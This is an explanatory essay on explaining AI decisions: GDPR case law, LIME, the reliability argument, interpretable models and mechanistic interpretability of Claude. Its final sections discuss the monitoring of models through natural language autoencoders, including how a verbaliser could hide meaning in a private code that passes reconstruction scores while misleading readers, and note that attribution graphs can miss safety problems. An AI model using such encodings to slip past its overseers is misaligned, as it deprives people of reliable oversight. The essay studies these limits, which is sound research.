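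Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had gone against her. The company argued that trade secrecy protected everything else. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that CK had not received enough information. A second court had to enforce that decision, and it asked the Court of Justice what the company must disclose. An expert appointed by the second court wanted CK to have the data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the company told her.

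The judges replied on 27 February 2025. In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), they reasoned from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, and CK could not properly contest one without understanding the reasons for it. She was therefore entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The judgment fills this in as follows:

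- The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used.
- A complex formula will not do, and neither will a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.
- The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- A national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

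If a company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access in such cases, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this.

By this standard, the bank could not satisfy Sara's request by giving her the 50,000 weights. "You are a risk" would fail too, because it identifies none of her data. The answer about a higher income might pass, although the judges said only that a national court *could* accept an answer of that kind. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out an answer that mentions her income but conceals that her birthplace was the deciding factor. The judgment gives applicants somewhat more than Zednik expected in 2019, when he wrote that the law did not entitle them to know how a program uses their data.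 The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that applicants must be able to understand both which of their data the company used and how it used them.

### Whether a simplified explanation is false

A concise explanation has to leave out most of the network, and some tools go further and describe the network as something it is not. One is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used to highlight the snow behind the husky. To explain Sara's refusal, LIME would make many copies of her form with some entries changed and run each copy $z$ through the network to get its estimate $f(z)$. It would then look for a simple formula,

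$$g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots,$$

whose results come close to the network's on forms like Sara's. It does this by making the sum

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible, where $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble her real form. The weights in $g$ indicate how much income, debt and the other entries mattered.

The network doesn't add up entries in this way. Fleisher quotes critics who say that such tools produce only "ersatz understanding". They argue that the formula computes something different from the network and sometimes gives different answers, so it probably provides no significant understanding of the network. Fleisher accepts both observations but rejects the inference, because scientists learn a great deal from models that are false in the same two ways.

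His main example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure $P$ and volume $V$ of a gas to its amount $n$ and temperature $T$, with $R$ a constant. The law treats the molecules as if they never attract one another, which is false of every real gas. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation. A more accurate equation includes the attractions, but students who learn the simple law still understand something about why the pressure in a sealed container of gas rises when it gets hot. They also learn from the omission that the attractions hardly matter under ordinary conditions.

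The comparison works best if we separate the simplified formula from what the bank says based on it. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends using such approximations to derive explanatory statements about the original model. These statements can be true even though the formula is false. Sara needs to know that a higher income would have led to approval, which the bank can confirm by running the network itself. She doesn't have to believe that the network adds up entries.

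The greater danger is that a simplification leaves out something that matters. Sullivan describes a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the modellers later removed it. The gas law ignores the attractions between molecules, but it still works at low pressures and high temperatures because the attractions barely affect the pressure under those conditions. At high pressures they have a larger effect, and scientists use another equation.

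Sullivan takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens a strict condition that fits both cases: a simplified account may distort only what made no difference to the outcome. She turns it into a test. Let $X$ be the entries on Sara's form, $D$ the network's decision, and $I$ the entries that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Then the decision should stay the same when we remove any of the irrelevant ones:

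$$D(X \setminus Y) = D(X)\quad\text{for every } Y \subseteq I.$$

If the bank's explanation leaves out her postcode, the network should still refuse her without it.

This test can miss a reason for the decision. Suppose the network refuses everyone with a low income and everyone born abroad, and Sara has a low income and was born abroad. Removing her birthplace changes nothing, so "your income was too low" passes, but the bank would still refuse her if she doubled her income. Sullivan discusses a second test that would catch this, because it requires the simplified model to agree with the network on every input, including a well-paid applicant born abroad. She suggests that an explanation may have to pass both tests.

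Existing tools fall short of this. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the model it was meant to explain, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers have built programs that rely on one feature while LIME's explanation points to another. Sullivan knew of no experiment that directly ran the removal test, so her conclusion that these tools often distort what mattered rests on indirect evidence.

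Fleisher thinks a model may leave out factors that make a difference if doing so reveals a pattern people care about. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours with a model of an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction both affect how real bats evolve, but including them would obscure the long-term benefit of returning favours. LIME likewise ignores entries that would matter only if they changed a great deal. Fleisher defends this because small changes are more useful to applicants.

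This freedom suits biologists, who choose which pattern to study and whose readers know what they left out. Sara doesn't know what the bank left out or whether it would have changed the answer, so the strict condition is right for her, at least for any factor that helped decide her case. Some networks' decisions, though, may have no account that meets this condition and is short enough for her to grasp.

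## Whether a reliable system needs an explanation

Some philosophers think that a system with a good enough record needs no explanation. Their best examples come from medicine. Paracetamol relieves pain, and people have trusted it for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that this trust comes from clinical trials and the agencies that review them, not from knowledge of the mechanism.

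A plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Aristotle was interested in knowing why, but he warned in the *Nicomachean Ethics* against demanding an explanation in every subject, since in some it is enough to establish the fact.

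### The argument from reliability

The case against requiring explanations has four premises:

1. It is reasonable to rely on a process for a task if there is good evidence that it does the task reliably, even if nobody knows why it works.
2. Test results can provide good evidence of how reliable a learned system will be in use.
3. People can get the other things they want from explanations, such as protection against discrimination, by other means.
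4. Machines should not have to meet a higher standard than the people who do the same work, and those people cannot fully explain their decisions either.

A learned system that does well in tests therefore needs no explanation, as long as its users have secured those other things without one.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend the first two premises for computer simulations. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe almost no large simulation. Durán and Formanek instead adopt a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Their evidence of reliability comes from checks of the program and its results, tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change, the successes and failures of earlier simulations, and expert knowledge. They think much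 of this applies to other uses of computers too. But a trained network lacks the equations that scientists put into a simulation and that experts can judge, so more of the evidence has to come from tests.

For the third premise, Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. A bank worried about discrimination can compare its refusal rates across groups. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that allocates donor organs, where the main moral question is whether the resulting distribution is fair. A description of the calculation would not answer that question. A fully transparent program could still be bad, for instance if it lowered a patient's chances of getting an organ because they drove a red sports car.

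Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue for the fourth premise. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant within seconds, and people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords wanted to keep AI out of decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Zerilli and colleagues call this a double standard, because no human official has to meet that requirement. They support a legal right to an explanation and object only to demands for an account of the machine's inner workings, so their argument supports less than the conclusion above.

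### The pneumonia patients

In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues described a case that has become the standard reply. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat low-risk patients at home and keep its beds for the others. The team tried several methods, including neural networks and a program that produced rules people could read.

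The neural networks were right most often. One of the readable rules would have sent home pneumonia patients who also had asthma, although asthma makes complications much more likely. The rule fitted the records because the hospital had always sent such patients to intensive care, where the care was so effective that they almost never developed severe complications. Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the same pattern, although nobody could see it in them.

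This undermines the second premise, that test results show how reliable a system will be in use. The hospital's records allowed the team to estimate

$$P(\text{complications}\mid x,\ \text{usual care}),$$

where $x$ is the information about a patient. To decide whom to send home, the doctors needed

$$P(\text{complications}\mid x,\ \text{sent home}).$$

Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients develop complications in intensive care and 30% would do so at home. A network that predicts 5% will pass any test based on the hospital's records, because the asthmatic patients in them all received intensive care. If doctors then send such patients home because their predicted risk is low, the patients lose the care that made the prediction accurate, and the complication rate rises to 30%.

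Someone who accepts the reliability argument can reply that the network correctly answered a question about usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. Regulators approve drugs for particular uses after trials of those uses, and they could treat learned systems the same way. This is a good reply, but it makes the second premise much harder to satisfy, because testing the network's advice directly would have meant sending asthmatic patients home to see what happened. Reading the rule revealed the danger without risking anyone's life, although the doctors also had to know enough about asthma to recognise it.

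Some conditions are also hard to think of in advance. Nautilus describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson of Sussex University produced in 1996 using software that tried thousands of arrangements of components. The circuit told two audio tones apart almost perfectly. Thompson was surprised to find that it needed several components that weren't physically connected to the rest but affected their neighbours through small changes in the electric field. When he copied the layout to another batch of components, or just changed the temperature, the circuit failed completely.

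Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mentions a network for medical X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word described the equipment, not the patient, so such a network may do much worse in a hospital with different machines. A test at that hospital could reveal this, but somebody has to think of running it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, acknowledge the argument that extensive testing reduces the need to understand a system, but reply that it is unclear how to judge when the tests are sufficient and varied enough.

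### Accurate but inconsistent

A high score can hide failures even when conditions stay the same. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy (*Humanity's First Exam*, November 2026). For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

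The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. When one success in several tries was enough, they scored 100%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right with probability $0.97^4 \approx 0.89$, and twenty with probability $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$. A company that sees "97%" and gives the model a twenty-step job may not expect it to fail almost half the time.

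These figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers started only from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They also don't show that users need explanations, since Kelly and colleagues found the inconsistency by asking repeatedly, without looking inside any model. They also found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so users can tell where to be careful. Someone making the reliability argument can accept all of this, but then needs evidence of consistency on the task in question, not just a high average.

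### Individuals and double standards

The third premise, that other means can replace explanations, is more plausible for groups than for individuals. Refusal rates may show that a bank treats men and women alike, but they won't tell Sara whether a clerk mistyped her income. Rudin describes this problem with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If the people who enter them make mistakes 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is

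$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73.$$

Rudin reports that such mistakes have sometimes determined whether a defendant got bail. A defendant who finds one needs to know whether it affected his score, and he cannot learn that from statistics about other defendants.

Babic and colleagues compare the justification they want to an appeal in an American federal court. The appeal judges look for errors and ask whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, but they don't try to discover her real motives. The comparison is less helpful for a program that outputs only a score, because there are no stated reasons to review. Someone else has to supply them, and those reasons may not reveal an error in the calculation.

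Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people may be as opaque as machines but denies that this settles what we should demand of machines. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for different goals. Prejudiced officials discriminate in predictable ways, but a program might find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

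Hill's objection justifies a higher standard for unfamiliar systems, but not for machines simply because they are machines. He allows that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and we had watched it for a long time. His disagreement with Zerilli and colleagues therefore depends largely on how much evidence we have about how a system will behave in new situations, an issue the pneumonia case also raises.

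### Models simple enough to read

Rudin thinks that when the stakes are high, we should avoid the problem by using models people can read. She opposes keeping an opaque model and adding a second program to explain it. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, and that nobody can be sure when to trust an explanation that doesn't.

Her main example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It goes through these rules in order and uses the first that applies:

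- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- If the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list $f$ with the lowest value of

$$\frac{\text{number of past cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f,$$

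where $n$ is the number of past cases and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On the Broward County data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check his age and his record against it in a minute. A judge can also see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it.

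Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful entries such as age or income. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct its data, which improved the predictions far more than the choice of method did.

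The comparison with COMPAS shows that a readable model can match a secret one, but not that it can match a neural network. COMPAS did not come from machine learning, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. But she also cites other studies in which readable models predicted rearrest about as well as standard machine learning.

Readable models did less well elsewhere. In Pittsburgh, the neural networks beat the readable rules. Nautilus also describes an insurance company that chose a readable model from IBM even though the neural network on offer was more accurate. In medicine, patients would bear the consequences of such a choice, and some critics call the preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers that clinicians may prefer readable systems to more accurate opaque ones. If so, a less accurate system that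 doctors use could help more patients than a more accurate one they ignore.

Rudin's proposal does not apply to large language models. Nobody has a short list of rules that can draft a contract or repair a computer program. Such a list works when each entry on a form means something by itself, but a language model has to handle almost any kind of text, where a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Babic and colleagues note that readable models are hard to build for text and images, and that an equally good simple model may not exist.

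Rudin suggests a law against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. Such a law would not affect most uses of language models, because no interpretable model performs as well at those tasks. It could still stop a court from using a language model to predict rearrest from a defendant's age and record.

### When a good record is enough

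The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* (2019) reports that the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm accepts opaque systems when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, as in targeted advertising. A good track record is also enough when people can check each output themselves, as they can with a formal proof.

High stakes alone do not make an explanation necessary. Suppose a program detects cancer in scans better than doctors do, in trials at hospitals like the ones that will use it. Suppose also that the hospitals using it keep checking its answers against patients' later outcomes. Rejecting the program because nobody can explain its answers would lead to avoidable deaths.

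The critics are right about the pneumonia patients, because acting on the predictions would have changed the conditions that made the predictions accurate. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it may prevent a system from working in new settings or lead doctors to use it badly. The critics are also right when someone needs to contest a decision about herself, or when a readable model would work equally well.

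Language models are a harder case. They have excellent records on many tests, but people keep giving them tasks they haven't been tested on, often with no easy way to check the result. For those tasks, there is no track record to rely on and no interpretable model to use instead.

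## Explaining an output by the computation inside the network

Researchers can try to find out what a language model's network computed even when they can't rely on the model's record or replace the model with a simpler one. In this work, called mechanistic interpretability, they look for meaningful parts inside a trained network, work out what each does, and test whether the parts together produce the output.

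### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation is about the network itself. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes the program that picks each token, and often a search engine or other tools. If someone reads a chatbot's chain of thought to learn why it recommended a hotel, they are explaining the larger system, because the network ran once for every token of that text and the program picked a token after each run.

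An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an example of an explanation that fails this test, which is that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. The causes come in a sensible order, but the aether, a substance that physicists once thought filled all space, does not exist. LIME's formula for Sara's loan also fails the test if someone offers it as a description of the network.

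A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" doesn't qualify because it gives no steps, although it mentions only real things. "The heart exists to pump blood" doesn't qualify either, because it gives a purpose instead of a process. The term is broader here than in Salmon's account of the same name and also covers Woodward's work.

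An explanation is *falsifiable* if it could fail a test. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), gives its highest rating to methods that require clear, testable predictions and penalise explanations that no data could refute. For example, "If we suppress this part, the model will stop naming Texan cities" could easily turn out to be wrong, whereas "This part helps the model with geography" predicts almost nothing.

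An explanation of this kind has to describe how the network computes its outputs as well as predict them. Imagine two pocket calculators that always give the same answers, although one adds digit by digit and the other looks up each sum in a stored table. A description of the table would correctly predict the answers of both calculators, but it would be wrong about how the first one computes them. The description therefore has behavioural faithfulness to the first calculator but lacks mechanistic faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call mechanistic faithfulness "explanatory faithfulness" and require the explanation to give intermediate values that closely match the network's activations at every layer.

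A complete list of the network's arithmetic passes this test perfectly, but people would learn as little from it as Sara would from the bank's 50,000 weights. It is hard to find a much shorter explanation that still matches what the network does.

### From neurons to features

A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its value is one of the numbers in the activation. Explaining a language model one neuron at a time is hard because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

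They therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that often correspond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a rhyme. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites an activation $a$ as a sum:

$$a \approx c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + c_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Each $d_i$ is the fixed pattern for one feature, and $c_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. The tool learns the patterns from many activations, under a penalty that keeps almost all the $c_i$ at zero for any one text. The patterns come without labels, so a person or another model has to read the passages where a feature is most active and label it. The label may be too broad, or it may describe something that merely tends to accompany the real trigger.

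A list of active features does not by itself explain an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that features describe activations in isolation, while much of a model's behaviour comes from components that work together across layers. Researchers call a set of connected components that produces some behaviour a circuit. Most current work looks for circuits, but other kinds of explanation are possible. In the 1990s, for example, researchers looked at networks that read a sentence piece by piece and described them as machines that moved between a limited number of states.

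### How researchers build an attribution graph

In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published a method for tracing how features lead to a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features were active and how much each contributed to the others and to the next token.

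Language models of this type contain two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and the layers between them, called multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, process the information at each position separately. The researchers began by training a substitute for the MLPs, using features in place of neurons. If $y_l$ is what the MLP at layer $l$ puts out and $\hat{y}_l$ is what the substitute puts out, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

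$$\sum_l \lVert \hat{y}_l - y_l \rVert^2 + \lambda P$$

The sum is small when the substitute copies the MLPs accurately. The penalty $P$ grows as more features become active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers call the combination of the substitute and the original attention layers a replacement model.

In tests on a smaller model, the best copy chose the same next token as the original in only half of the cases, on a set of prompts that left out the easiest ones. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore corrected the copy in two ways. They added an error term wherever its output differed from the original's, and they took from the original how much each position attended to every other. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt, but nobody can say what the error terms mean.

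The researchers could then draw the graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. An arrow from feature $i$ to feature $j$ has the strength

$$A_{i \to j} = c_i\, w_{i \to j},$$

where $c_i$ is the activity of the first feature and $w_{i \to j}$ is the weight of the connection between them. If a feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5, it contributes 2. Because the attention is fixed, the contributions simply add up, and the arrows into a feature account for its entire input.

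Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group related features by hand, such as several about Texas.

The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers intervene on the features in Claude itself and compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

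### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Claude might have done something similar, or it might have memorised a sentence like this one during training.

In the graph, features for Dallas increased the activity of features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" increased the activity of a group that makes the model name a capital city. Together, the Texas features and the name-a-capital group raised the probability of "Austin". Alongside this two-step route, the graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which looks like a memorised shortcut.

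The researchers settled on labels and groups for the features, then suppressed the groups one at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the name-a-capital features hardly changed, and Claude answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the name-a-capital features, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals.

In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", although "Dallas" was still in the prompt. If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing these features should have made no difference. Swapping in features for other places also worked, but some places that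 were not American states needed a stronger intervention.

Woodward's account of causal explanation requires this kind of evidence. The actual value of the intermediate step was Texas, and the same generalisation correctly predicts the output when that value is California. The experiment also supports calling the features representations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations carry information about a thing, the model uses that information, and an intervention can make the activations misrepresent the thing. The experiment illustrates the third condition, since Claude answered as if Dallas were in California when the California features were active.

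Some of the checks are weaker evidence than they appear. During an intervention, the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas prompt was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the network's computation.

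One large gap arises because the method takes attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that Claude answered "B" because of a feature active on the correct option, but not how Claude had identified that option as correct, which happened in the attention layers. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns by the features that produce them, so this limit applies mainly to the original method.

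Error terms can also hide the important part of a computation. When a user used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask for malicious software, Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

Sometimes an output depends on a feature being inactive. Claude has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and they seem to be on by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. The graphs show only active features, so the researchers found this mechanism by comparing the prompt about Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

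The replacement model might also produce the same output as the original through a different computation. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside both models and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn against relying on their method to certify that a model is safe. The method sometimes reveals a problem, but it could easily miss one, so finding none is weak evidence of safety.

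### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A circuit that passes every test its discoverers can think of might still be one of many that would have passed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to check every possible explanation.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

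The researchers ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each part as logical operations such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per part. This gives about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with each other.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two ways of computing XOR and searching the network for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps, including under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each way.

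The 85 circuits are the less worrying result, because a part that can compute XOR alone need not be the part that computes it in the complete network. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed the same kind of intervention test that supports the Texas step.

This is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation. They adapt an argument philosophers use to defend the truth of successful scientific theories. They reason that an explanation that predicts a network's activations very well at every layer is roughly right, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. But if thousands of incompatible explanations succeed, most of them are wrong, so wrong explanations can succeed without a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their standard is stricter because it covers the activations at every layer, while many of these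 circuits leave neurons out. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring explanations to account for whatever they exclude. This would probably reduce the number of candidates, but they don't show that only one would be left.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, which is encouraging because language models perform many tasks. But the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

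An engineer who only needs to predict a system's behaviour can use any of several explanations, provided they are interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts make when they look for a circuit and found that defensible choices led to different circuits, which were not functionally interchangeable. A company that submits a circuit to a regulator could therefore change its evidence by changing its method, without doing anything improper.

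In the Dallas example, these results cast doubt on the claim that the diagram shows *the* procedure Claude follows. They cast less doubt on the narrower claim that a representation of the state affects the answer, because replacing that representation changed the answer as predicted.

### Translating activations into English

An experienced researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand an attribution graph, and longer to test it. In May 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced a tool whose results are in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains two language models as a pair. The verbaliser receives a single activation from the model under study and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce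 the activation, and the result is compared with the original.

If $a$ is the activation and $\hat{a}$ the reconstruction, the loss is the average squared distance between them:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \bar{a} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The pairs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

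The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the model writes nonsense, because the model has never received an activation where a word would normally go. So the researchers first trained both halves on another Claude model's summaries of the text that had led to each activation. This alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to better reconstructions and penalised it for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

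They tried the tool on a rhyme that Lindsey and colleagues had studied. The prompt gives the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. For the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit.

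The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Claude's real activation at the line break. One new second line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded about half the time, and some failed attempts produced odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

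The experiment shows that what the description picked out has some influence on the rhyme. But the edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and report another experiment that avoids the problem. They asked Claude for an odd number when a line of code rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and altered the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it could not have worked just by making a particular word more likely. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

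The descriptions also contain invented details. One for the rabbit couplet quoted a line about a short, sweet verse, but the prompt contained no such line. Another, for a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage did not mention. The rate of these errors stayed about the same during training even as the reconstructions improved. General themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers advise people to read the descriptions for themes and check anything important by another method.

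They followed this advice when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began, so the team suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

### What a good reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the training score measures the wrong thing. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs information that identifies it, but not information about what it does. They imagine a reconstructor that recovers only the idea of Texas, whether it is given "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both phrases would get the same score, but only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas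 to Austin. A false statement about an activation's role doesn't lower the score unless it changes the reconstruction. The Sacramento experiment was a better test because Claude could have kept answering "Austin", which would have shown the explanation to be wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth affects the score. Deleting true claims from descriptions made the reconstructions worse than deleting false ones did. Šekrst and Geld reply that all these claims were about the text Claude had read, not about what Claude was doing with it, which is what people most want the tool to reveal.

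Denamganaï (2026) proves the objection in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. If the verbaliser always swapped the words "cat" and "dog", and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would not change, but every human reader would be misled. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that the words mean what they seem to mean. In practice, Anthropic's descriptions show little sign of a private code, since translating them into French or paraphrasing them barely lowered the score.

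Denamganaï also measured what readers can learn from such descriptions, using two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. On a scale where 0 is the result with mismatched evidence and 100% is perfect, programs that relied on the autoencoder for Qwen scored 58% to 74% at identifying the conversation an account described. They did much worse at telling a true account from one with a detail or two changed. A language model judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma from the descriptions, but 92% to 100% from the conversation itself.

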